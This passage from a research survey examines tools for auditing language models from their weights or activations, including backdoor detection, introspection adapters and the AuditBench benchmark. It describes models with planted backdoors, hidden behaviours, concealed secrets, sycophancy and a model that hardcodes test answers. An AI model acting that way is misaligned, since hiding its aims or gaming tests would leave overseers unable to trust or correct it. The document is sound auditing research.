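The labels in *LoRAcles* also take less work to produce because they are answers to questions about existing documents, whereas Shenoy and colleagues had to invent each behaviour and generate examples of it. In one training example, the question is what the model was trained to know or do, and the answer describes practical advice on managing asthma. Nobody has to decide in advance which behaviours matter, so any collection of text can supply more examples. The Qwen3-Coder version was trained on about 13,400 adapters,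 each fitted for only 16 steps.

Giving the interpreter the wrong direction tokens tests whether it uses the weights. On 181 adapters it had not trained on, its average loss per token of the correct answer was 1.80 with the right direction tokens, 2.49 with random ones and 2.68 with those of another adapter. Each token of the correct answer was therefore about 2.4 times as likely, on average, with the right direction tokens as with another adapter's. Another adapter's tokens were worse than random ones because the interpreter relied on the misleading information in them.

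Small technical choices can make an interpreter ignore the weights completely. In *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, ceselder describes a version trained on adapters with ranks from 1 to 32 that did no better with the right tokens than with the wrong ones. LoRA normally divides a change by its rank, and ceselder attributes the failure to the resulting 32-fold variation in token size. Dividing by the square root of the rank fixed the problem. The explanation may be incomplete, though, because the interpreter rescales every token anyway. According to *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, a version for the model Olmo also ignored the tokens at the usual injection strength. Its developer fixed this by raising the strength eightfold, and in a later version only twofold.

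The interpreter identifies the subject of a fine-tune more reliably than the details. According to its model card, it may describe the right event but give the wrong name. It can read only adapters for its own base model, because the same direction can mean something different in another model. *LoRAcles* says these interpreters often hallucinate and report only the most prominent changes.

### Reading raw weights

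Kabra and colleagues give their interpreter, the Weight Oracle, all of a network's raw weights except the token embeddings, with no base model for comparison. The Weight Oracle is built on Qwen 2.5 3B, and its targets are one-layer transformers that sort four-token sequences into ten classes. A learned layer expands each row of a target's weight matrices from 8 or 16 numbers to 2,048, the size of Qwen's activations, and adds a marker for the matrix the row came from. Qwen then processes the expanded rows like words, followed by a question.

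Before asking about backdoors, Kabra and colleagues tested whether Qwen could use the weights at all by training it to predict the target's output. One test required Qwen to find the largest entry in the product of a weight matrix and a vector, the basic operation in nearly everything a transformer computes. Qwen's accuracy stayed near chance, 10%, for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%.

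The next task was to simulate the target's whole MLP block in one pass. If h is the input to the block, the output is

h + W₂ · GELU(W₁h)

where GELU is a simple nonlinear function. Accuracy stopped at 45%. The cause was the first term. The block adds its result to h instead of replacing it, so h alone is a fair guide to the output, and a classifier that used only h reached 45.1%. Qwen had learned to read h and disregard the weights. It could multiply a matrix by a vector, but it could not learn to chain several such steps in one pass.

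Kabra and colleagues therefore split the target's computation into five passes through Qwen. In each pass, Qwen multiplies one weight matrix by a vector, and ordinary code does the rest, such as applying GELU and adding h. Accuracy on new targets rose to 99%. A few lines of code could do the multiplications too. The experiment is useful because it shows that a language model can extract exact information from weights it has never received before, as long as it does not have to combine the steps itself.

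For auditing, they trained an oracle to answer 17 fixed questions, such as whether a network has dead neurons or an unusually strong path through its attention weights. None of the networks it was trained on had a backdoor, but some had harmless faults, such as amplified attention matrices, random noise added to their weights, or 2 to 8 of their 16 neurons switched off. The fault most like a backdoor made one token favour one class wherever it appeared.

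They then tested the oracle on four kinds of backdoor and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Backdoor | Oracle | Hand-made statistic on attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Same, trained to evade the statistics | 0.82 | 0.80 |
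| Trigger in last position | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Faint backdoor that often fails | 0.77 | 0.45 |

The statistic was designed for backdoors that use attention, and it did slightly better than the oracle on the simplest of these. It did no better than chance when the trigger was in the last position, where the backdoor largely bypasses attention. The oracle was less accurate there but still did better than chance, which suggests that it learned more than a single pattern from training on varied faults.

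Kabra and colleagues say that their oracle detects statistical traces of backdoors rather than the mechanism. This seems right, because its overall AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73 when they started its training from the model that had learned to simulate networks. The score rose to 0.97 for triggers in the first position but dropped to 0.50 for faint backdoors.

The method is also hard to scale because every row of every matrix takes up a token. Llama 3.3 70B has roughly 6.7 million rows in its layers, each with thousands of numbers. A LoRAcle for Qwen3-Coder needs 5,376 tokens because it reads only a compressed change to the weights.

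### Can general-purpose models read weights without training?

Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra can interpret raw weights, at least for small networks. Given the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network and no tools, Astra named the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. Honnibal (2026) pointed out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra read raw weights only in the experiments on small networks. For the language models, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights.

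The result on games is real but depends on how the networks receive their input. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra and Opus 5.5 named the right game every time, but did no better than chance on shuffled weights. However, each first-layer weight corresponds to a known board square and object type, so a simple heat map of these weights shows people much the same thing. Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on new games. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra located all nine holes and named the game but did not work out which action hits a mole.

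Audits of language models gave similar results. Goworek and colleagues had Astra compare the weights of two models with 190 million parameters, one of them poisoned to write gibberish after a keyword. Without running any code, Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 trials when the poison was present throughout training. In those trials, it relied on the fact that some rare tokens had trained values in one model but still had their starting values in the other. It took those tokens for the trigger, but they were probably a by-product of the gibberish, and it never found the keyword. When the poison came at the end of training, it identified the poisoned model in 7 of 10 trials. Given one harmless adapter and one with a backdoor, it chose correctly in 13 and 17 of 32 trials at two levels of reasoning effort, no better than chance.

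A general-purpose model also has a prior from whatever it read in training. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a famous dataset of animals and vehicles, but also named CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed changed the order of the CIFAR-10 outputs, the model still found which outputs belonged together, but it named them in the standard order, so every name was wrong. A developer who trains an interpreter chooses its prior by choosing the training networks, but nobody chose the prior Opus 5.5 used here.

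In another experiment by Takehi and colleagues, which Ahmed describes, Astra could not identify from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic. It succeeded once it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns, which come from running the models.

### Do introspection adapters read weights or draw on self-knowledge?

An introspection adapter only alters what the fine-tuned model computes and never receives the weights as input, so there are two possible explanations for why it works. The adapter may have learned to translate the effects of a weight change into words, or the model may already represent what it has learned to do and the adapter only gets it to put this into words. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapters act mainly on weights or on activations. Shenoy and colleagues favour the second explanation, and their main evidence is that a very small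 adapter can be enough.

They trained a series of increasingly simple adapters on Qwen3-14B. The simplest is a steering vector, a list of 5,120 numbers added to the activations at layer 20. It is the same for every fine-tune and every token, so it cannot store a mapping from hundreds of possible changes to their descriptions. Even so, correct reports were 2.38 times as common with the steering vector as with no adapter. A rank-1 adapter at a single layer, which adds one fixed direction in an amount that depends on the token, achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on all layers. The model itself must therefore do most of the translation of changes into words.

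Single-layer adapters worked best near the middle of the model. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that the adapter puts the model into an "introspection mode", which must begin early enough for later layers to act on it. They also applied the model's output layer to its intermediate activations, a technique called the logit lens, and found signs of the learned behaviour even without an adapter.

Another experiment suggests that the adapter reads more than what fine-tuning changed. Shenoy and colleagues took an AuditBench model with a hidden behaviour, used it as the base for a new set of fine-tunes, and trained an adapter on those. Every training network had the hidden behaviour, but no label mentioned it. When they attached the adapter to the AuditBench model with no further fine-tuning, the model reported its hidden behaviour in 8% of answers. A second AuditBench model tested this way did so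 in 10%, and the rate without an adapter was 0%. The rates were higher, at 22% and 26%, when the behaviour was new to the adapter's base model, so the adapter responds better to changes.

The results from the small adapters do not settle the question by themselves. In a separate comparison of Qwen3 models, fewer than 10% of reports were correct without an adapter. If the same was true here, the steering vector was right less than 24% of the time. The larger adapters must have learned something more, which could be a better way of asking or some real translation. *trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* found a similar pattern in interpreters of activations. Vectors with about 1/600 of an activation oracle's trained parameters came close to its accuracy at naming a Taboo model's secret word, but were much less accurate on facts from invented biographies. A steering vector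 may be enough to bring out a single prominent idea, while details take more training.

Running a fine-tune can reveal more than reading its weights. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the instruction documents that had been compiled into adapters. They first trained an interpreter to turn an adapter's weights into a prompt for a writing model. It recovered 22.7% of a document's key instructions with the right adapter and 22.5% with the wrong one, so reading the adapter barely helped. They estimate that the interpreter passed on about one bit of information about the document, while identifying one of the 11,000 training documents would take 13.4 bits. They then attached the adapter to its base model and trained a small writer on top, much like an introspection adapter. This recovered 39–44% of the instructions with the right adapter and less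 than 2% with the wrong one.

That success came from adapters that had stored the document's text. Trained writers recovered just 1–2% of the instructions from adapters trained only on the behaviour the document produced. Most of Shenoy and colleagues' fine-tunes also learned only from examples of behaviour, yet their adapters produced correct one-sentence descriptions. Models may be able to state the gist of what they have learned but not the details.

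Self-knowledge would also explain why these adapters do so badly with triggers. When Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on their cipher models, it never mentioned a cipher. They point out that the cipher names had appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to write. If the adapter can bring out only what a model can express about itself, training it on more networks may not help it name such triggers. An interpreter that takes the weights as input does not depend on the target's self-knowledge, and *LoRAcles* reports the first real success at describing triggers in words, for triggers defined by meaning rather than by an arbitrary code.

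## How much accuracy is lost by sharing one interpreter?

A shared interpreter answers questions about a new network using what it learned from other networks. Optimising separately for the new network might produce a better answer, and the accuracy lost by skipping this step is called the amortization gap. Researchers have measured this gap directly in systems much simpler than language models. The evidence on interpreters of whole networks is rougher because most of it compares different tools rather than the same tool before and after optimisation.

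### Two sources of error

For a throw of 13 metres, the posterior over angles has two peaks. If the inference network can only answer with a single bell curve, even the best one will miss a peak or cover angles that are almost impossible. This loss is called the approximation gap, and searching for a better bell curve can't remove it. The network may also put its bell curve in the wrong place because it has to handle every distance with the same weights, and this further loss is called the amortization gap.

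Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, gave a formula for each. Let p be the true posterior for an observation, q the shared network's answer, and q* the best answer of the same form for that observation. Then

approximation gap = KL(q* ‖ p)

amortization gap = KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p)

The two add up to KL(q ‖ p), the total error. If the total is 0.50 and the best bell curve would still have an error of 0.20, the amortization gap is 0.30. A larger network or more training could recover the 0.30, but only a more flexible form of answer could recover the 0.20. (The KL divergence here runs in the opposite direction to the one in the log loss. The same split works in both directions.)

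### Measurements on images

A variational autoencoder learns to generate data, such as images, from a short list of hidden variables. Its decoder turns the variables into an image. Its encoder infers the variables from an image in a single pass, which makes it an amortized inference network. The encoder usually outputs a separate bell curve over the possible values of each variable.

Nobody can calculate KL(q ‖ p) directly, because p is unknown. But it is possible to calculate a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to the image x:

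L[q] = log p(x) − KL(q ‖ p)

The amortization gap is then L[q*] − L[q], and the approximation gap is log p(x) − L[q*]. Cremer and colleagues found q* without using the encoder. For each image, they started from a standard bell curve and adjusted it for that image alone until the bound stopped improving. They estimated log p(x) separately with a compute-intensive sampling method. The per-image optimisation took so much computing that they did it for only 1,000 images from each of two datasets and 100 from a third.

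| Images | Encoder | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Standard | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Larger | 1.46 | 1.11 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Standard | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Larger | 3.65 | 3.09 |
| Simplified colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Standard | 14.75 | 37.47 |

Amortization caused about half of the total error on digits and 72% on the photographs, so the price of sharing rose with the difficulty of the problem. The larger encoder had 500 units in each hidden layer instead of 200. It reduced the amortization gap by 17% on digits and 27% on clothing. (The approximation gap also changed, because Cremer and colleagues trained a new decoder with each encoder.)

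These figures come from images in the training set. In another experiment, a larger encoder overfitted its 50,000 training images, and its answers on new images were clearly worse than those of a smaller encoder with a more flexible form of answer. Shenoy and colleagues had only 682 fine-tunes, so enlarging an interpreter to reduce the loss of accuracy may be riskier than enlarging an image encoder.

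A more flexible form of answer can also reduce the amortization gap. Cremer and colleagues froze one decoder and trained very simple encoders for it, with no hidden layers. When the encoder could produce only bell curves, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats. When it could bend those curves into other shapes, the amortization gap fell to 12.86 nats, while the approximation gap fell by only about 1.5 nats. The parameters that bent the curves made up for some of the encoder's lack of capacity.

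The approximation gaps are small partly because a variational autoencoder's decoder trains together with its encoder, so it can learn to have posteriors that bell curves fit well. The gap on digits was 3.90 nats with no hidden layers in the decoder and 1.63 nats with four. Interpreters probably lack this advantage, because a target model does not adapt to its interpreter.

The amortization gap can vanish, but only if the best answer depends solely on what the shared network receives, the network is flexible enough to compute it, and training finds the right weights. Making the network larger does not make up for missing input. Mencattini and colleagues studied missing input in SAEs for images, which normally encode each patch of an image separately even though neighbouring patches often show the same object. When they let the encoder use the neighbours and changed the training loss to match,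 it recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic tests. Activation oracles can also lack the input they need, for example when the text does not trigger a hidden behaviour.

### Why an SAE's encoder misses some codes

An SAE's encoder multiplies an activation by a matrix, adds an offset and sets low values to zero. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder of this form cannot recover the right features for every activation, even in cases that a slower method could solve. The theorem applies when N features, at most K of them active at once, are compressed into an activation of M numbers, where K is at least 2 and M is smaller than N but at least K log(N/K).

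As a small example of the problem, suppose an activation x has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, whose directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 120° apart. At most two features are active at once, and their strengths are never negative, so every activation has exactly one correct code. To find the strength of feature 1, the encoder computes w·x for some learned vector w and replaces negative results with zero.

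If feature 1 is active alone with strength 1, the result should be 1, so w·d₁ = 1. The result should still be 1 if feature 2 or feature 3 is also active, so w·d₂ and w·d₃ must both be 0. But three directions 120° apart add up to zero, so w·d₁ would also have to be 0. No choice of w meets all these requirements. Adding an offset does not help, because doubling the strength of feature 1 has to double the result.

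The natural compromise is to set w = d₁ for feature 1 and do the same for the other two. This gives the right code whenever only one feature is active. But when features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, each halves the other's result, so the encoder returns 0.5 for both. The reconstruction then points in the right direction but is half the right length, so the squared error is 25% of the activation's squared length. A search over codes for this one activation would bring the error to zero.

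The general proof uses the same limitation. The encoder computes N values from only M numbers by a linear map, so those values can vary in only M independent ways, and the simple function that follows cannot supply the rest. The theorem shows that the gap is above zero but doesn't give its size. It also assumes that activations are sums of a few features, which is only a hypothesis for language models.

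O'Neill and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by sharing one encoder across activations, using synthetic data with 16 features, 3 of them active at a time, in 8-dimensional activations. One of their methods kept a trained SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation. Because only the encoder changed, this comes close to isolating the effect of amortization. They also tried encoders with hidden layers. They report that the more sophisticated methods were substantially better at finding the correct codes and needed little extra computing. On GPT-2 activations, encoders with hidden layers also gave more interpretable features than ordinary SAEs did. Anyone who already has an SAE can therefore recover some accuracy without training a new dictionary. These results cover only sharing across one model's activations, not sharing across models.

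### What a strict test on whole networks would need

A strict test for an interpreter of whole networks would measure a trained interpreter's accuracy on a new target, then optimise the interpreter on that target alone and measure again. This is difficult because the optimisation needs an objective that doesn't include the correct answer. Cremer and colleagues could improve an answer for one image because the bound depends only on the image and the model. The loss of an introspection adapter, however, requires the correct description of the target. Training on that description would teach the adapter to reproduce it, so a perfect score afterwards would not show how well the adapter can interpret the target.

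A natural language autoencoder avoids this problem because its reconstruction error needs no labels. An activation oracle could continue training on the target's activations with context prediction, which also needs no labels. It could then answer questions about a secret that the training never mentioned. But lower loss on a label-free task does not guarantee better answers. In the Taboo experiments in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, training an oracle on the same fine-tuned model it had to interpret made it much worse at naming the secret word.

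The main evaluations of these interpreters did not include such a test. Karvonen and colleagues applied their oracles to fine-tunes without training the oracles further on them, and Bauer and colleagues suggest training on fine-tunes' activations for future work. Adapting an interpreter to its target in this way would make it semi-amortized.

Accuracy on new targets of a familiar kind roughly indicates how large the amortization gap could be. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on held-out fine-tunes from the same categories. The share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion. The remaining 22.7% includes the amortization gap, but also wrong labels and behaviours that the adapter could not have identified with any weights. The improvement with size resembles the effect of Cremer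 and colleagues' larger encoder, but here the larger model is both the interpreter and the target, and it may represent more information about its own behaviour.

### AuditBench

AuditBench compares auditing tools by how much they help an automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. The investigator can always chat with the target and write system prompts for it, and Sheshadri and colleagues give it one additional tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. The team ran this 16 times for each tool on each of the 56 targets.

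| Tool | Success rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | 59% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Best earlier white-box tool | 44% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Chat only | 35.5% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
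| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | Sheshadri and colleagues |

The white-box tools in AuditBench, which read or change the target's internals, are SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens. The three scaffolded tools are black-box, meaning they use only the target's text. For each scaffolded tool, a second language model writes many varied prompts, runs them all, and gives the results to the investigator. In text completion, the target continues a passage without the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the investigator chooses the first words of the target's reply.

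Shenoy and colleagues' adapter scored six points above the 53% they give for the next-best tool, but only one point above a tool that scored 58.0% in AuditBench's own results. Even if the two sets of runs are comparable, a one-point lead means little, because the randomness of the investigations alone gives the difference between two tools a standard error of up to about 2.3 points. Both teams also had some opportunity to tune their methods to the benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and Shenoy and colleagues chose the combination of training categories that worked best overall.

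Success rates varied widely between targets. Text completion succeeded 82.6% to 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, probably because a model trained on such documents tends to reproduce them when it continues raw text. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained on chat transcripts. The hardest targets were transcript-trained models whose second round of training had also explicitly penalised confessions. On these, tools averaged 22.2%, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

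The most effective tool also varied by behaviour. Chat alone exposed one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 for an SAE, 14 for an activation oracle and 15 for scaffolded text completion. No white-box tool helped expose another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Scaffolded user sampling revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the target model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The white-box tools that read activations used 50 generic prompts, which would not have triggered the behaviour. An introspection adapter does not need such a trigger, and Shenoy and colleagues' adapters reported the behaviour in some answers.

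AuditBench measures a tool together with the investigator using it, and the investigator often fails to use good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered the ordinary text completion tool, the investigator never used it. One target had learned to cheat on programming problems by hardcoding test answers. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made the investigation worse, because they falsely reported misbehaviour and the investigator followed up these reports.

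The introspection adapter probably lost accuracy in the same way. For 50 of the 56 models (89%), at least one of its answers included a correct description, but the investigator succeeded in only 59% of runs. The investigator often had to pick out the correct description from among false ones. A better investigator could raise the 59% without any change to the adapter.

AuditBench does not measure the amortization gap, because its tools differ in what they receive, how they work and how easily Haiku can use them, and because some of the tools that the adapter beat, such as activation oracles, are also amortized. The results do show that an interpreter shared across fine-tunes can achieve the best performance so far on this kind of task, or very close to it.

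### Models with secrets

Karvonen and colleagues compared activation oracles with methods that other researchers had adapted by hand to particular tasks. The target models came from an earlier study and had been trained to conceal three kinds of information. Twenty fine-tunes of Gemma 2 9B each concealed a Taboo word. Others had been trained to assume that the user was a man or a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B followed an extra instruction, given in encoded form, without revealing it.

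The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best white-box method. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The white-box methods were pipelines of one to four steps, based on the logit lens for these two tasks and on SAEs for the user's gender. The researchers asked the oracle one question, the better of two they had written and tested on separate validation prompts. On two of the three tasks, the oracle also matched or exceeded the best black-box method, which was to have the target complete a user message beginning with words like "The secret is".

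These results suggest that a general interpreter need not be less accurate than specialised methods, but 21% is still a low score. The low score is partly due to the choice of input rather than the oracle's training. Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the activations from the whole prompt for consistency, but found that a single well-chosen activation worked better on Taboo.

Another of their experiments comes closer to comparing a shared method with one tuned to the target. The targets were six models fine-tuned to give harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The established method, Activation Difference Lens, takes the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned model and its base, then uses it to steer the model. Researchers have to tune the steering strength for each target over about 100 trial outputs. The oracle received the same differences, a type of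 input it had never trained on, along with one fixed question. Both methods scored about 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means identifying the subject of the fine-tuning. Most of the targets showed no broader misbehaviour that could have earned a higher score. The tuning therefore produced no visible gain in accuracy, although such a coarse measure could miss a real difference.

### Tasks on which oracles did badly

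Models with planted secrets may be unusually easy to interpret. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) therefore tests the published oracles for Qwen3 on more ordinary behaviour. It also guards against "text inversion", in which an oracle answers a question by reconstructing the nearby text and reasoning from that. Oracles can often do this because they train mostly on context prediction. The answer may be correct, but an auditor could have obtained it by reading the text.

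The oracles did poorly in tests where text inversion could not help. In one test, the researchers asked the oracle which number the target would give for an arithmetic problem before the target answered. The oracle kept giving 10 and 12, whatever the problem. In another test, the target worked on puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact, and the researchers inserted the same words into its reasoning in both cases. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it reported missing information for 59% of the passages from complete puzzles.

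The most disputed result concerns sycophancy. Jakkli and colleagues collected 20 answers from Qwen3-32B, half of which had changed to agree with a preference the user had hinted at. The oracle's AUROC (where chance is 0.5) was 0.60 when it received the whole answer and about 0.55 on a related question. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to one model's activations for one question, reached 0.77. That score is probably too high because the researchers tested the probe on the same examples they had fitted it to, so the gap probably overstates the accuracy lost by using a general interpreter. With only ten answers of each kind, the oracle's 0.60 also has a standard error of roughly 0.13.

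Bauer and colleagues replied that oracles do better than such results suggest. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 for every sycophantic answer and 0.1 for every other answer. It will answer "No" each time and be right half the time, but its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly, for an AUC of 1. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. An auditor could recover most of that signal by using a few labelled examples to move the threshold for "Yes".

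The reply doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUCs rather than accuracies. It could if they calculated those AUCs from the oracle's yes-or-no answers instead of its probabilities. The number of examples and the choice of activations may also have contributed. The choice of activations made a difference when Bauer and colleagues tested the original oracle on why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It matched a copy of Qwen that had the full text when given about 20 activations, and scored higher than the copy when given 50. Giving the oracle more input removed a loss that might otherwise have been attributed to sharing.

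Linear probes remain a useful standard because each probe is fitted to a single model and question. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on a set of narrow tasks about a model's reasoning, and these oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. If a general oracle scores below a probe on new examples, the difference is a fair estimate of the accuracy lost to generality on that question. This estimate requires labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't have.

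### Why this is no contest with circuit discovery

None of AuditBench's tools traces circuits, so the 44% for the best earlier white-box tool is not evidence about circuit discovery. AuditBench also could not score a circuit directly, because it scores descriptions of the hidden behaviour, and someone would first have to work out from the circuit's components and connections what the model does. Faithfulness tests measure how much of a behaviour a circuit preserves, so they could not score an introspection adapter's one-sentence report.

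For the model that hardcodes answers to programming tests, the explanation "I hardcode the expected outputs when I can't solve the problem" would be a complete success on AuditBench. A circuit for the same behaviour might show which features detect an unsolvable problem and which then promote the hardcoded answer, and researchers could test the circuit by suppressing those features. A fair comparison would need a task that suits both methods, such as predicting how the model will behave after someone disables a particular group of features.

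## What happens when the target model is unlike the training networks?

Most targets in these accuracy tests were small fine-tunes of the same base model as the training networks. The models that companies most want to understand may differ from the training networks in many other ways. Researchers in simulation-based inference call it misspecification when the training cases and the real case come from different processes. This mismatch is more dangerous for a shared network than for a method that works on one case at a time.

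### Wrong assumptions and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose the simulator for the thrown ball allows only light winds, so no simulated throw goes beyond 20 metres. Someone then throws the ball 30 metres in a gale. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which searches for the posterior separately for each observation, is still run with the light-wind simulator. If it converges, it returns the posterior that Bayes' rule gives under the light-wind assumption. This would probably be a narrow peak near 45 degrees, because every other angle makes a 30-metre throw even less likely. The answer may well be wrong, since a ball thrown at many different angles could travel 30 metres in a gale. But it follows from stated assumptions, so a person who learns about the gale can correct them and run the search again.

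An amortized network has no such guarantee. It was trained to minimize its average loss over simulated throws of at most 20 metres, so training did not determine its output at 30 metres. It may return 45 degrees, 10 degrees, or the two peaks that suit a shorter throw, and it may do so with high confidence. Kühmichel and colleagues warn that under such a mismatch the output may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. Neither the answer nor the stated uncertainty then has a clear meaning, because both reflect the training data and the network's tendencies.

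A mismatch can also produce data that looks ordinary. If the tape measure reads two metres short, a 15-metre throw is recorded as 13 metres, which is a familiar input. The network and the sampler both return the correct posterior for a 13-metre reading but are wrong about the throw, and a check for unfamiliar inputs would not detect the problem. A change in base rates is a similar problem for interpreters, because each backdoored or clean network may look like the ones in training when only the proportions differ.

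Interpretability has no equivalent of the converged sampler, because nobody can calculate the probability that a training pipeline would produce a particular set of weights. The nearest equivalent is the causal test in per-model analysis, which does not depend on any training networks.

### Remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to model the mismatch itself. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, assume that a real observation is a simulated one plus some error of unknown size. They first train networks on simulated pairs as usual. Then they take a set of real observations without labels and adjust the error model, α, to make those observations as probable as possible under

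p(x_real) = E[p_α(x_real | x, s)]

where the average runs over settings s from the prior and outputs x from the simulator. This brings the corrected simulator as close to reality, in KL divergence, as the chosen form of error allows. Finally, they train the inference network again on simulated outputs with the learned error added.

One test simulated an epidemic in which the "real" data differed from the simulator in only one way: weekend reports missed 5% of infections, which then appeared in Monday's figures. The test measured how often the network's credible ranges contained the true infection and recovery rates, on a scale where 0 means as often as they should and −0.5 means never. The ordinary network scored −0.45, which made its uncertainty estimates almost useless, while the corrected network scored 0.05. The correction also helped when only the prior was wrong. For networks trained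 on typical Milky Way stars and tested on an unusual, metal-poor stream of stars, the scores were −0.29 without the correction and 0.01 with it.

The method needs more than about 100 real observations, and someone has to choose the form of the error. O'Callaghan and colleagues consider this choice unavoidable. Unlabeled data can't show whether a surprising observation comes from an unusual setting or a fault in the simulator.

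Another remedy corrects the input and leaves the trained network unchanged. Suppose a network infers the angle from the average of 100 throws, and someone has typed 130 instead of 13 for five of them, raising the average to 18.9 metres. The method in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) would search for the average whose predicted throws best match the whole set of measurements. Its measure of distance limits the influence of any one extreme value, so the 95 correct measurements outweigh the five errors and the search returns about 13. The network then receives an input like those it was trained on. The method assumes that only a fraction of the data is bad.

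A third approach changes the rule for updating beliefs. Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, use generalised Bayesian inference, which replaces the likelihood with a loss L:

p(s | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ p(s) exp(−β n L(s))

The number β sets how much weight the data get relative to the prior. If L is the average of −log p(x | s) and β is 1, this is Bayes' rule. A single extreme measurement can then outweigh all the others. Bharti and colleagues choose a loss that gives extreme measurements less weight, and prove the result is robust to outliers. The proof does not cover a simulator that is wrong about every measurement.

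Repairing summaries and down-weighting outliers both require many measurements of the same thing, most of them sound. These methods might help an activation oracle that receives 50 activations, a few of them odd. But when the target model itself is unfamiliar, the same unfamiliar process produced all its weights, so an interpreter that reads those weights has no sound majority to rely on.

Error models fit the problem better, at least for fine-tunes. Public repositories could supply thousands of unlabelled fine-tunes, though researchers would still have to guess how real fine-tuning differs from their own. A frontier developer with only a few snapshots of its model would have far fewer than 100 observations.

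### How a frontier target can differ

The evidence is much better for some kinds of difference than for others.

| Difference | Example | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | One model in 100 has a backdoor, not one in two | Arithmetic from measured error rates |
| Training settings | Another rank, learning rate or number of epochs | Boëlle and colleagues |
| Kind of behaviour | A hidden aim behind many habits | Shenoy and colleagues; Kabra and colleagues |
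| Origin of the behaviour | A side effect that nobody intended | *Introspecting Alignment Shifts* |
| Full training | Months of reinforcement learning, not a small adapter | A few tests on small models |
| Architecture | Layers of a different size or design | No test of one interpreter applied unchanged |
| Scale | Trillions of parameters | No test of an interpreter trained at one size and used at another |

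### Base rates

False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. At the threshold described earlier, Kabra and colleagues' weight oracle catches 94% of the simplest backdoors but also flags 20% of clean networks, so a flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 4.7 (94/20). If half the models are backdoored, 82% of flags are correct, but if one in a hundred is, only about 5% are.

Out of 10,000 models at the lower rate, the oracle would flag 94 of the 100 backdoored ones along with 1,980 clean ones. This would still be useful to someone with a second test that is easy to run, because it rules out nearly four fifths of the models and misses only six backdoored ones. But for half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to below 1% without the oracle detecting fewer backdoored models. Kabra and colleagues consider 20% too high for deployment.

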